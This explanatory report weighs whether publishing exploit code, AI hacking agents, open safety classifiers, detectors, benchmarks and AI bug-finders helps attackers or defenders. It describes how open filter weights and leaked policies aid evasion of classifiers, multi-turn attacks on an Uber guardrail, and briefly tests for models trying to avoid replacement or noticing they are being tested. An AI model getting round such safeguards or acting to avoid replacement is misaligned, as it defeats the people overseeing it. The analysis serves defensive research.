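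In one attempt at a fairer comparison, the researchers looked only at flaws that let an outsider run their own code on the victim's computer. They found that attack activity was nearly 30 times higher where exploit code was public. This comparison controls for the kind of flaw but not for how many people use the product. The counts may also include legitimate tests run with published tools, which sensors can record as attacks.

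*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* likewise found that publication speeds attackers up, but found no change in the total volume of attacks. The results may differ because that study looked at the disclosure of flaws, while the factor of 15 is for working code. A convincing answer would require researchers to choose at random whether to publish or withhold exploit code for similar flaws, which would be hard to do on real systems.

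The more useful finding for a developer may be that timing matters. Kenna and Cyentia recommend leaving more time between the patch and the exploit code, and praise Google's Project Zero for adding 30 days to let organisations install a fix before the full details appear. Many researchers do not wait that long. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* counts 63,862 flaws listed between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2.6% had public demonstration code, but in 56% of those cases it appeared within a week.

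### Leaked and captured tools

Statistics on published code leave out tools that their owners meant to keep secret. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers released attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including EternalBlue. Within weeks, the makers of the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to attack computers around the world. The leak would have changed little if ordinary attackers had already had something as good, so WannaCry suggests that secrecy had kept a valuable tool from them.

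The 2019 reply to Thompson draws a different lesson from the leak. The leak led to fixes and made the NSA's tools recognisable, and organisations that patched in time could avoid WannaCry. The theft also showed that even one of the world's best-funded hacking teams could not keep its tools secret for ever. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy permanently, but it doesn't show that the years of secrecy made no difference to criminals.

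A rival can also copy a tool by observing its use. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, believes that the Chinese group APT3 obtained one exploit by watching an attack from the Equation group, which many researchers link to the NSA. APT3 was apparently monitoring the network under attack, and it rebuilt what it captured for a fraction of the cost of developing the original. Check Point inferred this from similarities in code. If it is right, a capable rival had an equivalent exploit long before most criminals could have made one.

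Whether attackers would have had a tool anyway therefore depends on the attacker and the tool. A state intelligence service may already have a tool that most criminals could not make. The share of attackers who lack an equivalent, which was 30% in the example, could be close to zero for a basic password stealer and close to 100% for a new method that only a few experts understand.

### HexStrike AI

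AI hacking agents published for testing raise the same question, but they have a much shorter track record. HexStrike AI, which appeared in 2025, connects language models to more than 150 security programs and turns a user's vague instruction into a series of technical steps. Its developer designed it for red-team testing.

According to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), within hours of the release, attackers on hidden forums were discussing how to use it to exploit three flaws that Citrix had just disclosed in its NetScaler networking products. The attackers claimed that HexStrike made exploitation much faster.

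That claim became firmer as others repeated it. Check Point's bulletin, *Threat Intelligence News* (2025), says HexStrike reduces exploitation time from days to minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* reports that attackers were "already" abusing it, citing what Check Point had seen on the forums. The OECD's register of AI incidents draws on press articles, and its entry, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), states that use of the software had directly led to actual harm.

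iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* shows how much of this rested on forum talk. Check Point had posted screenshots of messages from "alleged threat actors". Such messages are good evidence that people wanted to use HexStrike, but forum users have reasons to boast, and a screenshot can't establish that a break-in took place. Confirmation would need something like traces of the software on a victim's system.

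Red Hot Cyber notes that intruders were already exploiting one of the three flaws in Citrix equipment and had left backdoors on compromised machines. These intruders had a working method at about the time Citrix announced the flaw, which weakens the case that HexStrike was responsible. An AI tool would at most have made them faster, though it might have given the people asking about it on forums an ability they lacked, if it worked as they claimed.

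The evidence therefore doesn't confirm that publishing HexStrike, an AI testing tool, caused harm, but that doesn't show that publishing it made no difference, because investigators may have no way to tell an attack run through HexStrike from one in which a person used the same security programs by hand.

### Teaching AI agents to hack

Some researchers who expect attackers to acquire such agents argue that defenders should build better ones first. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this case in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They imagine a criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by the cost of skilled labour. In the past, the criminal had to concentrate on a few valuable targets or send the same simple attack to everyone. An agent can tailor its attack to each of thousands of targets, including obscure systems that were never worth a human expert's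 time.

An agent can make money from attacks even if it rarely succeeds. Attacks are worthwhile financially when the chance of success multiplied by the average profit from a success is greater than the cost of an attempt. Fang's website agent cost about $4 a run. At that cost, an agent that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would break even if each success brought in $4,000. Fang's agent was attacking practice websites, so these figures only illustrate why a low success rate may be enough.

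Zhuo and colleagues doubt that existing safeguards can prevent AI-driven attacks. Developers can remove exploits from a model's training data, train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers or restrict who may use it. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model can switch off the filters and retrain the model to comply. Closed models can leak, or somebody else can build an equivalent. The researchers therefore call AI-driven attacks inevitable and want defenders to practise with their own offensive agents.

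They do not propose publishing the offensive agents. Under their plan, developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a release tier based on how dangerous it is. Offensive agents would work only in audited "cyber ranges", which are replicas of real systems that have no access to the public internet and keep tamper-evident logs of everything the agents do. Developers would then use the results to train and release separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws.

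The reasons for this plan also cast doubt on it. If closed models leak and rivals reproduce them, an agent in a cyber range could also leak or be reproduced. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such abilities in responsible hands is a significant challenge, and suggest having the computer system restrict them to authorised users instead of relying on the model to refuse. The plan also requires a clear division between attack and defence, but an agent that explains the cause of a flaw also tells its user where the flaw is, and an attacker can use that information too.

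Their account of how agents develop gives a better reason for containment. They describe workflow agents, which follow steps laid out by experts and use existing tools, and trained agents, which would learn by practising in simulated networks. In February 2026 they thought workflow agents could find minor flaws and solve contest problems, and called trained agents "underexplored". Other people can copy a workflow fairly easily. Training an agent takes realistic environments, specialised data and a lot of computing, so withholding a trained agent would deny more to an attacker without those resources than withholding a workflow would.

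Zhuo and colleagues also consider the possibility that criminals will make little use of AI agents because they are unreliable and hard to keep hidden. They answer that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first, but spread once they saved attackers money. This is plausible and fits the popularity of Metasploit. But if cheap, convenient software brings more people into crime, as their argument implies, then a developer who publishes a convenient hacking agent may add to the number of attackers even though none of the agent's parts is secret.

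### How long withholding can delay attackers

Even if attacks are inevitable, withholding a tool can delay them. It is useful for a developer to estimate how many months this would gain, which depends on which part of the tool is scarce. If the scarce part is only a short program, like the 85 lines behind Fang's agent, keeping the code private mainly delays people who can't program and have to wait for someone to share a version.

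When the skill lies in the model, withholding it delays attackers until they can build one, steal one or download an equally capable open-weight model, whichever happens first. Suppose a criminal group would need 12 months to build the model, could probably steal it after nine and could download an open equivalent after six. Withholding the model then delays the group by six months. If open-weight developers cut their lag to three months, the delay falls to three, even though the group's own abilities haven't changed.

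The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by task. An open-weight model can match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at long, difficult intrusions, so a developer should measure the lag on the task that makes the tool dangerous. An attacker also needs enough computing power to run the model.

Delaying release by a few months can be worthwhile. In one version of the invented example, publication added 18 units of loss a year and prevented 12. If those figures applied to a hacking agent, withholding it for six months would avoid 9 units of loss but allow 6 that publication would have prevented. Once every attacker could download an equivalent, withholding the agent longer would avoid almost no loss, and defenders would still suffer one unit a month that it could have prevented, unless the equivalent was an adequate substitute for them too.

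OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 went roughly this way. After two students published their copy, withholding the model further kept little from anyone who knew about the copy, but researchers who wanted OpenAI's own version still had to wait.

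## Does publishing a safeguard or a test weaken it?

Developers withhold a hacking agent to keep its abilities from attackers. They also worry that a filter, detector or test may work less well once other people can study it.

A patch usually removes a software flaw for good, but nobody can repair a filter so completely. A filter learns from examples to separate acceptable text from unacceptable text, and it makes more errors than anyone could list. Retraining corrects some of the known errors and can introduce others. Knowing how a filter decides therefore also helps people work out where it fails.

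A test can lose its value without any attacker. If a developer trains a model on material that includes the test's questions, perhaps by accident, a good score no longer shows how the model would handle questions it hasn't seen.

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests checking what each tool's strength depends on. If it depends on a secret that the owner can easily replace, the owner can publish everything else, but if it depends on nobody having studied the tool, publication may remove that strength.

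### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 started a public argument about this risk. Most earlier filters had learned from thousands of texts that people had labelled as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. The filters learned patterns that separated the two groups but were not given the policy itself, so an operator who wanted to change the policy had to collect new examples and retrain the filter.

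In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company describes a model that reads the policy every time it runs.

1. The operator gives the model a policy in ordinary language and something to judge, such as a user's message, a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation.
2. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies.
3. It returns a verdict along with the reasoning, and the operator decides what to do with them.

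A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site could write one against reviews that look fake. Either site could change its rules by editing a document.

OpenAI first developed the method for its own use in a tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. It kept that tool private but released two of its open gpt-oss models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, retrained for the same job. The licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. OpenAI and ROOST also wrote a guide to drafting policies, the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

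The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives accuracy results from an internal test in which a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger model got every verdict right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and about 32% for the original gpt-oss models.

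OpenAI also acknowledges that filters trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than the new models on complex risks, and that the new models are too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI itself uses small, fast filters to select content for Safety Reasoner, but safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the computing power in some of its recent launches.

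The technical report contains less about people who try to fool the models. Its jailbreak tests measure whether the models refuse forbidden requests when someone chats with them, a use OpenAI advises against. In the test closest to deception, a user's message tries to make the model disobey its instructions. The smaller model scored 0.51, down from 0.64 for the gpt-oss model it came from, and the larger one scored 0.73, down from 0.78. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why the retrained models tend to do worse.

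### Krueger, Mavroudis and Trager

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article published a week after the release, quoted three specialists on the security risk. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the Montreal research institute Mila, said publishing the models could help attackers as well as defenders. He expected it to become easier to develop ways around these classifiers "and other similar safeguards".

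The second half of his warning matters because, as Nolan notes, hostile prompts developed automatically on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. Some of the harm could therefore fall on companies that never installed OpenAI's filter.

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain", but said that in the long term, sharing how defences work produces defences that are hard to get around. He thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its own models, since it has other safeguards and employs people to look for weaknesses.

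Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agreed that the release gave people who want to bypass classifiers a chance to learn how. But he said determined people would succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that defeated the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He thought an open filter was still useful against less determined people.

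Krueger and Trager could both be right. Krueger says evasion becomes easier, and Trager says this makes little difference to the people most likely to attempt it. Trager's argument assumes that casual misusers won't start trying to evade safeguards. But attack software spread to unskilled people once somebody had packaged it, and a prompt that defeats a popular filter is much easier to pass on than a program.

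Mavroudis's forecast depends on researchers finding the weaknesses, someone then retraining the model, and every site replacing its copy. Public criticism did make cryptography stronger, but a cryptographer can often identify the exact mistake in a design and remove it. A filter with many small errors may not improve in the same way.

Krueger's concern may also be smaller for this release than it would be for the first of its kind, because attackers already had many open filters to practise on and the gpt-oss models had been public since August 2025. ROOST, which helped OpenAI test the new models, argued in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that closed systems concentrate risk, but a popular open filter can do the same.

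### Tests of open filters since the release

Krueger's prediction would be fairly easy to test, but the later studies measured other things. Researchers could give one team of attackers the weights and let another team only send queries to a hosted copy, then compare how much harmful text each team got through.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open filters on 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 counted as unsafe. The smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models caught 24.9% of the unsafe texts and came 13th. The best, a much smaller model from Alibaba, caught 84%. Most of the OpenAI model's misses came from two of the four collections of texts.

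| Collection | Unsafe texts | Share caught by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 81% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 83% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 36% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 20% |

The labels in the last collection are debatable. Harsh and colleagues treated a text there as unsafe if Perspective API, the Google service whose biases outsiders had documented, scored its toxicity above 0.5. OpenAI's model applied policies the researchers supplied, and its classifications may sometimes have been correct where they differed from Perspective's.

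In OpenAI's own tests, the same model scored 79.9% on ToxicChat, a public collection of questions to a chatbot. The score combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its alarms are correct. On the new benchmark, the model scored 38.0% on the same measure. A gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on the policy and on who labelled the text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that the field has no common standard for such tests.

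The benchmark is relevant to the value of keeping a filter's weights secret, although it doesn't measure evasion. If a site's filter misses three-quarters of the harmful text that people write without trying to hide it, few of them will need to study the weights to get past the filter.

Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* gives more alarming figures. Testers got the smaller model to produce forbidden content in 18% of single messages and 92% of longer conversations. But they tested the models as chatbots, so the figures don't measure how well the models classify text. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems.

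*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Uber, comes closer to the question of what attackers gain from knowing about a filter. It describes a filter that checks whether a request falls within a particular AI agent's job, so that an assistant for booking rides won't give medical advice. The filter runs on a version of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, and compares each request with lists of the kinds of request the agent should accept or reject.

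The team had six AI models attack the filter over several turns, with three levels of knowledge. At the first level, the attackers knew the filter's general design. At the second, they knew exactly which model it used and how its prompt was organised. At the third, they had the exact wording of the list of permitted requests. Knowing the model gave them no additional advantage. The list helped them most, but the filter still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker with the list, and at least 90% in the other conditions.

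This result suggests that a written policy can work a little like a key, since a company could run a public model, keep its own policy private, and change the policy if it leaked. Pal and colleagues similarly released their benchmark and the lists from their experiments but withheld the prompt that Uber uses in production, citing security risks and proprietary details.

The experiment has two important weaknesses as evidence about open weights. Its attackers received facts about the model, but someone with a copy of the model could search it privately for errors. The attacking models also refused to take part in between 17% and 71% of first attempts, so a willing human might have done better.

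Some users of gpt-oss-safeguard keep their policy or their copy of the model private, while others make both public. Staff at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, were preparing to try the smaller model and discussed how to limit access to it on Phabricator, where their engineers plan work. Their usual solution is a service that only tools inside their network can use. With that setup, an outsider could download the same model but couldn't practise against Wikimedia's copy.

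OpenAI has also published some policies. Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps* describes ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, which developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard or other models. A site that adopts these rules unchanged loses whatever protection private wording would have given it, though many users would know roughly what the site forbids anyway. In return, the site gets tested wording for problems that developers often find hard to define, and it can edit the text.

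OpenAI made a different choice for a classifier that recognises images of child sexual abuse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the company offers it free, but only to vetted organisations and only through its own servers. In early internal tests, it cut the images reviewers had to check by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system. An offender with a private copy could learn what it misses. Sites also have less to gain from customising this tool, since they hardly disagree about what it should find.

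### Grover, SynthID and Meta's audio detectors

A forger can run fakes through a published detector, discard the ones it catches and release the rest. In 2019 the Grover team found that fakes filtered this way were harder to detect. Suppose a detector catches 90 of every 100 fake articles. The forger then has to produce about ten articles to get one that passes, and that one will pass on every site that uses the same detector. Writing ten articles would be a lot of work for a person, but a language model can generate them for very little money.

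Retraining the detector on many such articles helps, but defenders have trouble collecting them when they don't know which fakes got past.

Watermarks avoid part of this problem because they can use a secret key. Google's SynthID watermarks text by slightly changing how a language model chooses between likely next words, and the key determines the changes. Someone with the key can check whether a passage follows the expected pattern more often than it would by chance. Google DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code, so any developer can use it with their own key. Developers have to keep their keys private, because anyone who obtained a key could imitate the watermark.

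Google has been more restrictive with its image watermark. *SynthID-Image* discusses several arrangements, and Google chose to keep the software on its own servers and open the detector gradually. In May 2025 it announced a detection website for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. That November it began to let anyone ask its Gemini app whether an image had come from a Google model, while keeping the ability to limit repeated queries.

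A watermark can be removed even if its key stays secret. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper that favours wider access to models, treats watermarks as a way to trace content after the fact and acknowledges that sophisticated attackers often get around such defences. Anyone running an open model can also choose not to add a watermark.

Meta divided its defensive tools similarly in April 2025. It published Llama Guard 4, which checks messages and images against a list of hazards, and LlamaFirewall, which looks for attacks on AI agents and insecure code. Pal and colleagues note that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, so the company evidently did not expect publication to make it useless. But Meta offered its detectors of AI-generated speech only to selected partners, including the telephone companies AT&T and Bell Canada, which planned to use them against fraud.

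This division fits the Grover result. A fraudster imitating a voice could use a private copy of an audio detector to choose the most convincing recordings. Attackers can also study LlamaFirewall in advance, but an agent's operator can combine it with other protections, such as limits on what the agent may do. Someone listening to a fake voice on the telephone may have no other protection.

### How published questions enter training data

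Developers train language models on large collections of text from the internet. If a test is public, its questions can enter those collections through the original website, a copy, or a discussion where somebody posts the answers. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Test makers often add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can find and remove those files, but this works only if developers search for the string and copies of the test still contain it.

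SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented example, consists of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check it. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024 by having people review them for fairness.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of a widely used AI coding benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct answers (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

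Only the first of these faults came from publication. The faulty tests would have been just as faulty in private, and fewer people could have noticed. Keeping the list of problems secret might not have prevented the first fault either, since the problems and their fixes were already public in the projects they came from; a secret benchmark also needs new questions.

Filters, like the models they protect, can do better on published tests than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some filters had trained on the published prompts.

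The new prompts may also have been harder, because many of them disguised a harmful request as ordinary professional work. Another filter, from IBM, lost only 6.5 percentage points, so the new prompts were not equally hard for every filter, but this doesn't show which filters had seen the old ones. Testing the filters on fresh prompts of the same type and difficulty as the published ones would give a clearer answer.

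Contamination matters more for a safety test than for a programming test. A developer who overestimates a model's programming ability will soon find out, because the programs won't work. But if a model has learned safe answers to a well-known set of questions, the developer may not discover the mistake until someone asks a different question and the model does harm.

### Petri, Bloom and Inspect

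Some developers of newer testing tools publish software that generates tests, and rely less on a fixed set of questions. One example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, then one AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings while another scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic said it published Petri because no single organisation could check all the ways AI systems might fail.

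The first release came with 111 starting instructions. A developer could train a model on these, but memorising a transcript would be of limited use because each instruction leads to a new conversation every time it is used.

Anthropic dealt with contamination more directly with Bloom, which it released in December 2025. It explained that good tests take a long time to write and may become obsolete once they enter new models' training data. A researcher names a behaviour, such as a model trying to avoid being replaced, and Bloom writes fresh scenarios, runs them and measures how often the behaviour appears. Two research groups can compare their results only if they share the settings they used, because otherwise they will have asked different questions.

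Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, completely separates the code that runs a test from the test's questions. Anyone can write a test for Inspect and keep the questions private while using the same public code as everyone else. The institute released it in May 2024 to give governments, companies and academics a common way of running tests. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said that successful collaboration on testing required a shared and accessible approach.

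Using fresh questions only partly solves the problem. Thousands of scenarios written by one program may share a recognisable style, and a model trained on many of them could learn to behave well whenever it detects that style. Models already sometimes output remarks that a scenario may be a test. Publishing the program makes examples easier to produce, but it also lets outsiders look for the telltale signs and remove them.

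Uber's researchers used both public and private questions. Their published benchmark lets others compare filters, but Uber approves a new version of its own filter only after testing it on three collections, one of which comes from real traffic. The researchers also checked changes on examples that had played no part in making them, and accuracy on those examples rose from 91.9% to 96.7% over two revisions. If other companies spoil the public benchmark by training on it, Uber will still have questions they haven't seen.

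### Publishing interpretability research

The main worry about publishing interpretability research has been that it helps people build more powerful AI. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Understanding how a model works may help researchers make it safer, but it can also suggest ways to make it more capable.

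Interpretability research has already aided work on capabilities. The designers of H3, a type of language model introduced in 2022, tested it on tasks that interpretability researchers had linked to "induction heads", parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. From these tasks, the designers learned what some rival types of model lacked. This benefits science in general, and is a drawback only for people who think capabilities are already advancing too quickly.

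Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work. They recommended judging each piece of work by how much it helps safety compared with how much it could advance capabilities. Researchers would widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and would first show more worrying work to a few trusted people. This resembles the defence-dominant test, but the risk being weighed is faster AI development instead of attacks. It has a similar weakness, because the researchers making the judgement usually want to publish and may not foresee what others will do with a basic discovery.

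Published findings can also be misused. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that removing an open model's built-in safeguards takes little computing power, and that people have used some published findings to do it.

Outsiders can gain from published tools such as Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders (feature-finding networks) that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. Few university groups could have trained them, because the training took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

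Researchers at Stanford used some of Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compared methods of detecting concepts inside a model and of steering its behaviour. The sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods, and prompting the model worked best for steering. The result weakened the case for relying on sparse autoencoders, but Gemma Scope works as well as it did before, because the weights of the model it analyses no longer change.

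## Can defenders use the tools in time?

A release helps defenders only if they adopt the tool and act on what it finds. For a content filter, this may only mean installing it and adjusting a threshold. Tools that find software flaws demand more work, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Defenders have to complete five steps.

1. They learn that the tool exists and decide to use it.
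2. They get it running on their own software.
3. They confirm that each finding is real and serious.
4. Somebody writes a fix that removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the fix.

Attackers can skip the last two steps, although they have to turn a flaw into a working attack.

### A timing example

Suppose a published tool reveals a flaw in a program that many organisations run. Defenders start fixing their computers on the day of release and finish on day 60. If attackers have a working attack on day 5, a computer fixed on day 40 is exposed for 35 days. If attackers aren't ready until day 30, the same computer is exposed for 10 days, and any computer fixed before day 30 is never exposed.

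When attackers are ready on day *a*, (60 − *a*)/60 of the computers are still open, and those computers stay open for another (60 − *a*)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average exposure across all the computers.

| Attackers ready | Defenders finish | Still open when attacks begin | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 60 | 92% | 25.2 days |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 50% | 7.5 days |
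| Day 5 | Day 30 | 83% | 10.4 days |

The same tool can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose that without the release, attackers would have found the flaw on day 90, and defenders would have needed 60 days from then to fix it. Each computer would have been exposed for 30 days on average. With the release, and attackers ready on day 5, the average is 25.2 days, nearly five days less. But the release causes all its exposure in the first 60 days and prevents none until after day 90. Someone who assessed it on day 60 would call it a mistake, because total exposure stays higher than it would have been without the release until about day 126.

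This result assumes that attackers would certainly have found the flaw. If the chance was below 84%, the release would increase exposure on average.

### Anthropic's comparison with fuzzers

Anthropic made a similar forecast on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. In the accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes.

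When large-scale fuzzing began, people worried that it would help attackers find flaws faster, and it did. Fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project now uses them to test important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will also end up helping defenders more than attackers. But they warn that the transition will be "fraught", and that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies are careless about releases. They don't estimate how long the transition will last.

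The comparison with fuzzers has some weaknesses. A fuzzer produces a crash that a person must work out how to exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can often write the exploit as well. Anthropic tested this on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, leaving out some of the browser's normal defences. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Fuzzers also became useful to defenders partly because projects such as OSS-Fuzz devoted resources to testing other people's code. Language models may need similar support, and someone would have to pay for it.

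### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US military's research agency, DARPA, had already tried to build AI systems that would repair flaws as well as find them. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven of 42 teams reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked, and was written by a group that includes contestants and organisers. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers took real open-source programs and planted flaws in most of them. The systems had to search some programs in full and others only for flaws in recent changes.

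The scoring favoured repairs. A patch earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed, such as one that crashed the program, earned at most two. Late answers earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The news site CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones.

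DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the comparison is uneven, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking several of these. Repairing one flaw could take several tasks. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. An organisation running one system wouldn't pay for seven teams to do the same work, so its cost per flaw might be much lower. Neither the $152 nor the $6,600 includes the time a program's maintainers would spend checking the results.

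DARPA announced that all seven systems would become open source, and four teams published theirs on the day of the results. The contest's emphasis on repair therefore does not restrain attackers, who can download a system, use the parts that find flaws and prove they exist, and ignore the parts that write patches.

The published systems have since found many flaws, mostly when run by the people who built them. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of that. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives later results for individual teams. FuzzingBrain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, found 25 flaws in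 16 projects, and nine of those flaws had fixes.

Persuading other organisations to use the systems has been harder. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some couldn't get permission. Publishing the software had made it free, but these obstacles had little to do with price.

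Some people are trying to make the systems easier to run. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, reworked its system so that individuals could use it. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation took in OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) presents the framework as a way to make the contest's results usable in the real world.

### Confirming findings and writing fixes

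After the final, specialists checked the real flaws before anyone reported them. Woeste says they reproduced 27 issues, more than the 18 flaws that DARPA counted, but some were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when they process a file, so producing an error isn't a flaw under the project's own rules. The specialists did this checking for the maintainers, but most people who run a published bug-finder on someone else's program have no such team.

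The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, receive many bug reports from people who run AI tools on its code. *curl up 2026 summary*, by project leader Stenberg (2026), describes a period of worthless AI-written reports and the closing of curl's bug bounty, followed from about March 2026 by "high quality chaos", when the reports were better but there were still too many of them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* names HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty as another programme that closed because of its backlog.

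Accurate reports can also waste time. In one AI scan of curl, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg thought them so trivial that he considered withdrawing from the scheme. Eleven still needed attention when he wrote.

Mythos Preview's report on curl listed five flaws. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A later community effort found many more flaws. curl then fixed a record 18 flaws in one release, all of medium or low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

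The backlog is much larger across open-source software as a whole. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic wrote that progress no longer depended on how quickly people could find flaws, but on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

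Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days allowed by its policy. On 22 May, its public dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities, of which 97 had known patches (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it listed 5,087 disclosed flaws and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026), so the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. The real backlog may be smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports were probably wrong.

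Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked the published records in September and found inconsistencies. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed list showed 202. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing details. The company has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but this means slow patching also delays any outside check of its claims.

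Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic says business customers using its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explains that these customers were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

Volunteers could also ask AI to write the fixes, but they would still have to check them. According to a daily.dev summary of the OSS-CRS announcement, research has found that 20–40% of AI-written patches are wrong even though they pass automated tests.

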